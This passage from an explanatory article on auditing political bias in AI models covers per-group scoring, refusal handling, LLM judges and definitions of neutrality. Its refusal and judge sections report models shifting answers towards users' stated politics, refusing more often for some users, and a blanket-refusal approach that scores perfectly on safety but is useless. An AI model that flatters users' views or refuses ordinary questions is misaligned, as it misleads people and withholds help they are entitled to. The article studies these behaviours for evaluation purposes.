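| "80 percent likely to be left" for everyone | 80% if forced to choose | 0 | 0.16 |

The last strategy is also calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the people to whom the model gives an 80 percent chance of being left-leaning are left-leaning. Calibration isn't enough by itself, since this model can't distinguish between people. Its Brier score would fall further if it could.

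### When the average describes nobody

If Democrats rate an image 6 out of 7 and Republicans rate it 2, the average across equal numbers of each is 4. A model that predicts 4 matches the average but is off by 2 points for each group. Evaluators should instead ask the model to predict each group's rating and score those predictions separately.

| Predicted for Democrats / Republicans | Error against the average | Error for Democrats | Error for Republicans | Error in the gap |
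|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 / 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 / 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 / 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the two groups' errors would bring back part of the problem. If Democrats' average rating is 6 and Republicans' is 2, predicting 4 for both groups gives the same average error as predicting 6 for both, 2 points, even though the second prediction attributes the Democrats' opinion to Republicans. The make-up of the panel matters too. With three Democrats for every Republican, the panel's average is 5, and a model that predicts 5 for everyone is off by 1 point for Democrats and 3 for Republicans.

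A group's average can also hide disagreement within the group, because Republicans may average 2 when half of them answer 1 and half answer 3. Comparing whole distributions captures this, but D treats all wrong answers alike, so predicting 3 when everyone answers 2 looks as bad as predicting 7. For ratings on a scale, a better measure is

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of real and predicted ratings at or below k. W is 1 if the model predicts 3 for everyone and 5 if it predicts 7.

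The ratings have to come from people. Sirotkina notes that language models reproduce some groups' reactions more accurately than others', and that few benchmarks compare the models' simulated reactions to political images with real ones. According to Sirotkina, training a classifier on the full spread of people's answers instead of on a single label takes a one-line change in standard software.

The answer options matter as well. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks in which several answers can be reasonable. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible but has to pick one cannot record that doubt. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an option such as "maybe", or letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with a full set of options was as useful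 as three ratings without the full set. For images, "can't tell" and "depends on the viewer" would serve the same purpose.

The same study also compared five language models as judges of toxic comments. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the majority label led to performance up to 34 percent worse than that of the best alternative. But that figure assumes that 30 percent of the people who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", and nobody asked them. If none of them would have, choosing by agreement with the majority label gives the best judge, while using one of the distribution-based measures gives a far worse one. So no measure is best in every case, and auditors should choose one according to how people will use the results.

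### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor who wants to know whether a uniform or a flag changes the answer has to change that feature and nothing else in the picture. Even careful editing leaves traces, so the auditor should also make edits with no political meaning to some pictures, such as recolouring a parked car. If those edits change the answers as much as changing the flag does, the flag isn't the cause.

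The kind of picture can also affect the result. In a study by Park and colleagues, the distributions of people's moral ratings differed by up to 15.7 percentage points between two image generators. *VISTA* flagged LLaVA-NeXT 12 times for its answers about generated McDonald's pictures and 8 times when it used real photographs. The model still ranked highest, but its lead shrank. Auditors who test with generated pictures should repeat at least part of the test with real photographs.

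Repeating each prompt shows how much answers vary by chance, but extra repeats can't replace extra pictures. Suppose that scores vary between pictures with variance P and between repeated answers to the same picture with variance R. The average over n pictures with k answers each then has variance

(P + R/k) / n

If P and R are both 1, 50 answers for each of 10 pictures give a standard error of 0.32. Two answers for each of 250 pictures also make 500 answers, but the standard error is 0.08. Two answers per picture are enough to estimate the noise, because the estimate draws on all 250 pictures.

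Evaluations should also vary the wording of their prompts. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared fixed prompt templates with prompts written by a language model. The models refused 5 percent of the templated prompts and 2 percent of the model-written ones, and the paper gives the templates' more leading wording as a likely reason for the difference.

### Captions, logos and famous faces

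When a model assigns a political label to a picture of migrants with a caption about an "invasion", the label could reflect the picture, the caption, or both. To separate their effects, an auditor can pair each of two pictures with each of two captions, and add versions with only the picture, only the caption, and a written description in place of the picture. If the label changes whenever the caption does and never when the picture does, the model is basing the label on the caption.

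Masking logos, written slogans and well-known faces stops a model from using them as shortcuts. But a blurred patch can itself be a clue, so each picture needs a control version with a patch of the same size over something irrelevant. For faces, it also helps to ask the model who is shown and to report results separately for people it can't name.

Some shortcuts come from how researchers collected the pictures. Sirotkina considered adding a second collection to the training data for PVPS, but a program could tell which collection a picture came from 97 percent of the time. A classifier trained on both could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the politics. The result exceeded the 85 percent limit Sirotkina had set in advance, so the pipeline left the second collection out. The same check would be useful for any test whose left-wing and right-wing pictures come from different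 places.

It also helps to run the whole test on a model with a known skew, because otherwise finding no skew could just mean that the test is weak. In *VISTA*'s trial, the method detected 14 of the 15 models trained to be negative about a brand, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 15 models with harmless extra training and 1 of 15 with no extra training.

### How to score a refusal

Many tests drop refusals, as *Templated or fully synthetic?* did. That does little harm when refusals are rare. If a model answers a share c of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its accuracy on all the questions could be anywhere from

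c × a to c × a + (1 − c)

If a model answers 95 percent of the questions and gets 90 percent of those right, its accuracy on the full set is between 85.5 and 90.5 percent, depending on whether it would have gotten the skipped questions all wrong or all right. If it answers only 40 percent with the same accuracy, the range is 36 to 96 percent, and the 90 percent is weak evidence of how it would do on the questions it skipped.

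Counting a refusal as a moderate answer is worse, because it can give very different systems the same score. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used 7,500 text conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed their politics before asking a question. On a scale from 0 to 10 for views on abortion, a system can average 5 by always refusing, by giving everyone a balanced answer, or by telling each side what it wants to hear.

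Refusals also depended on the user. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. When Claude did take a position, its answers shifted slightly towards the user's side, by 0.30 points per step on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal users. But when Timoneda filled in the refused answers with worst-case values, the shift per step could be anything from −2.55 to 2.59. For GPT-5.5, which rarely refused, the range was 0.32 to 1.08. The data therefore support the claim that GPT-5.5 adapts to its users, but are not enough to tell whether Claude does. An image audit could use the same design, with a picture in place of the question.

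Refusal rates depend on what counts as a refusal. Timoneda includes answers that describe both sides without endorsing either, and by that definition Claude refused 92 percent of the time on abortion. Anthropic counts only failures to help with or answer a request, and reported refusal rates of 3 and 5 percent for two earlier Claude models on a much broader set of tasks. Howard and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". That works when the prompt demands a list of values, but a model writing a free-form description can avoid the question without using any such phrase.

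For images, it would help to sort the questions in advance by whether the picture contains enough evidence to answer them. The auditor can then report how often the model declines answerable questions and how often it answers unanswerable ones. Both rates are needed because a model can bring either one to zero by always answering or always declining. The auditor should also break both rates down by the group shown and by the politics of the image. A model that reads out nearly every left-wing placard but declines to read a quarter of the right-wing ones is skewed, even if it never mislabels anything.

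### Checking the judge

Thousands of free-form answers are too many for people to score, so researchers usually use a language model as the grader. These graders tend to agree with one another. In the comparisons Anthropic reports, its graders (two Claude models and GPT-5) agreed on 92 to 94 percent of cases, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85 percent.

High agreement between models can be misleading. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that on contested tasks, including classifying political affiliation, it can hide real disagreement among people. Models may also share a political bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judge models that its own tests had placed at different points on the political spectrum, and they agreed closely. But when the researchers gave them a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text, they scored the balanced one left of centre. One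 text is weak evidence, and the researchers may have misjudged its balance, but agreement among the judges could not have revealed a bias they shared.

Comparisons with people give mixed results:

- In Timoneda's study, the scores of the two judges correlated at 0.92 with each other and at 0.74 with those of a human coder.
- In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three judges agreed with one another about as well as three people did (0.79 and 0.77).
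- In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the judges' average score correlated at only 0.63 with the average of three volunteers from the researchers' lab. The researchers had deliberately chosen the condition in which the judges agreed least.

A judge can also apply the instructions in an unexpected way. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude, given the same criteria, did not. Evasive answers can therefore raise or lower a model's score depending on the judge.

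*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) offers some reassurance. It found, across four labelling tasks, that models' agreement with annotators depended mainly on how contested an item was, not on the annotators' demographic group. Howard and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they checked how GPT-5.4 sorted values into moral foundations. GPT-5.4 matched a jury of three other models on 90 percent of the values where the jury was unanimous, but on only 61 percent where it split two to one. Model judges therefore seem least dependable on contested cases, which matter most in a political test.

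The most direct check is to have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans score a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, then compare the judge's scores with each party's. If the judge matches Democrats 90 percent of the time and Republicans 70 percent, its average of 80 percent hides a partisan lean. With 200 answers, each percentage has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The subject's politics can also be hidden from the judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models on international conflicts, rescored some answers with the countries' names masked and found only a minor effect.

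### What would a neutral model do?

Suppose a model must label 100 campaign posters as left or right, and 80 of them come from the left. One idea of neutrality is equal label rates, with 50 posters given each label. To achieve this, the model must mislabel at least 30 left-wing posters, even if it can recognise all of them as left-wing.

Equal error rates sound fairer. If the model gets 10 percent of each side's posters wrong, it labels 72 + 2 = 74 posters "left" and 26 "right". More generally, if b is the share of left-wing posters and e is the error rate on both sides, the share labelled "left" is

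b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e

A model that mislabels left and right posters at the same rate will use the two labels equally often only if the posters are evenly split or the model is guessing. Equal error rates also don't make the labels equally trustworthy. If a model mislabels 10 percent of 80 left posters and 10 percent of 20 right posters, 72 of its 74 "left" labels are correct (97 percent), but only 18 of its 26 "right" labels are (69 percent).

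A test set with 50 posters from each side removes these conflicts, but they return when people use the model on an uneven mix. Error rates can also differ greatly between sides. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models identified 19.2 percent of far-left news content and 2.0 percent of far-right content, and often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. Overusing "left" labels could help a model find more left-wing articles, so an audit should also report how many of those labels are correct.

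Another option is to let a politically balanced panel decide. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) draws on 180,126 ratings of text answers by 10,007 Americans. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all of the 24 models leaned towards Democratic views, which makes the finding hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But a panel can perceive a slant in a correct answer, or call a picture neutral when a campaign is known to have published it. If Democrats see a strong lean to the right and Republicans an equally strong lean to the left, the panel's average is zero, the same as if nobody had seen a lean.

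A model that always declines has equal label rates and equal error rates because it produces no labels or errors, but it is useless. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes an evaluation of nine language models on 7,314 political queries, in which refusal scored 100 percent on safety but poorly on usefulness. The paper also describes John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect can't all hold at once. For images, a developer who doesn't want to favour either side could give a model the same instructions for both sides' posters, and the model could still make more mistakes about one side.

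*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) further argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are also a position. It recommends approximating neutrality and being open about the trade-offs. The best approximation depends on the question. Equal error rates on an evenly split set are suitable for questions with a factual answer, such as who published a poster. For audience ratings, the closest equivalent is equal error for each group. A balanced panel is most useful for the model's own descriptions, which have no correct answer to check against, as long as the auditor reports each party's ratings separately.

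### Beyond American politics

Much of this evidence comes from the United States. Anthropic's evaluation focuses on American debates, Park and colleagues' annotators were American or British, and PVPS was trained only on data from Americans. Timoneda's study gives a reason to test elsewhere, since results from one country's disputes may not hold in another's. Three of the six systems in the study handled Catalan independence differently from abortion. On Catalan independence, Claude refused almost all users, whatever their views. DeepSeek mostly refused on abortion but answered on Catalan independence and adapted to most users. Grok refused all users about equally often on abortion, but on Catalan independence how often it refused depended on their views.

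Existing image collections from other countries, such as the Dollar Street household photographs, the German campaign pictures and the Arabic memes, were each built for a narrower purpose. A test of audience evaluation would need supporters of several parties to rate the same pictures. With six parties there are 15 pairwise gaps, so it is simpler to report the error for each party's supporters and highlight the largest error. The scale may also have to change, since a dispute like the one over Catalan independence isn't simply between left and right.
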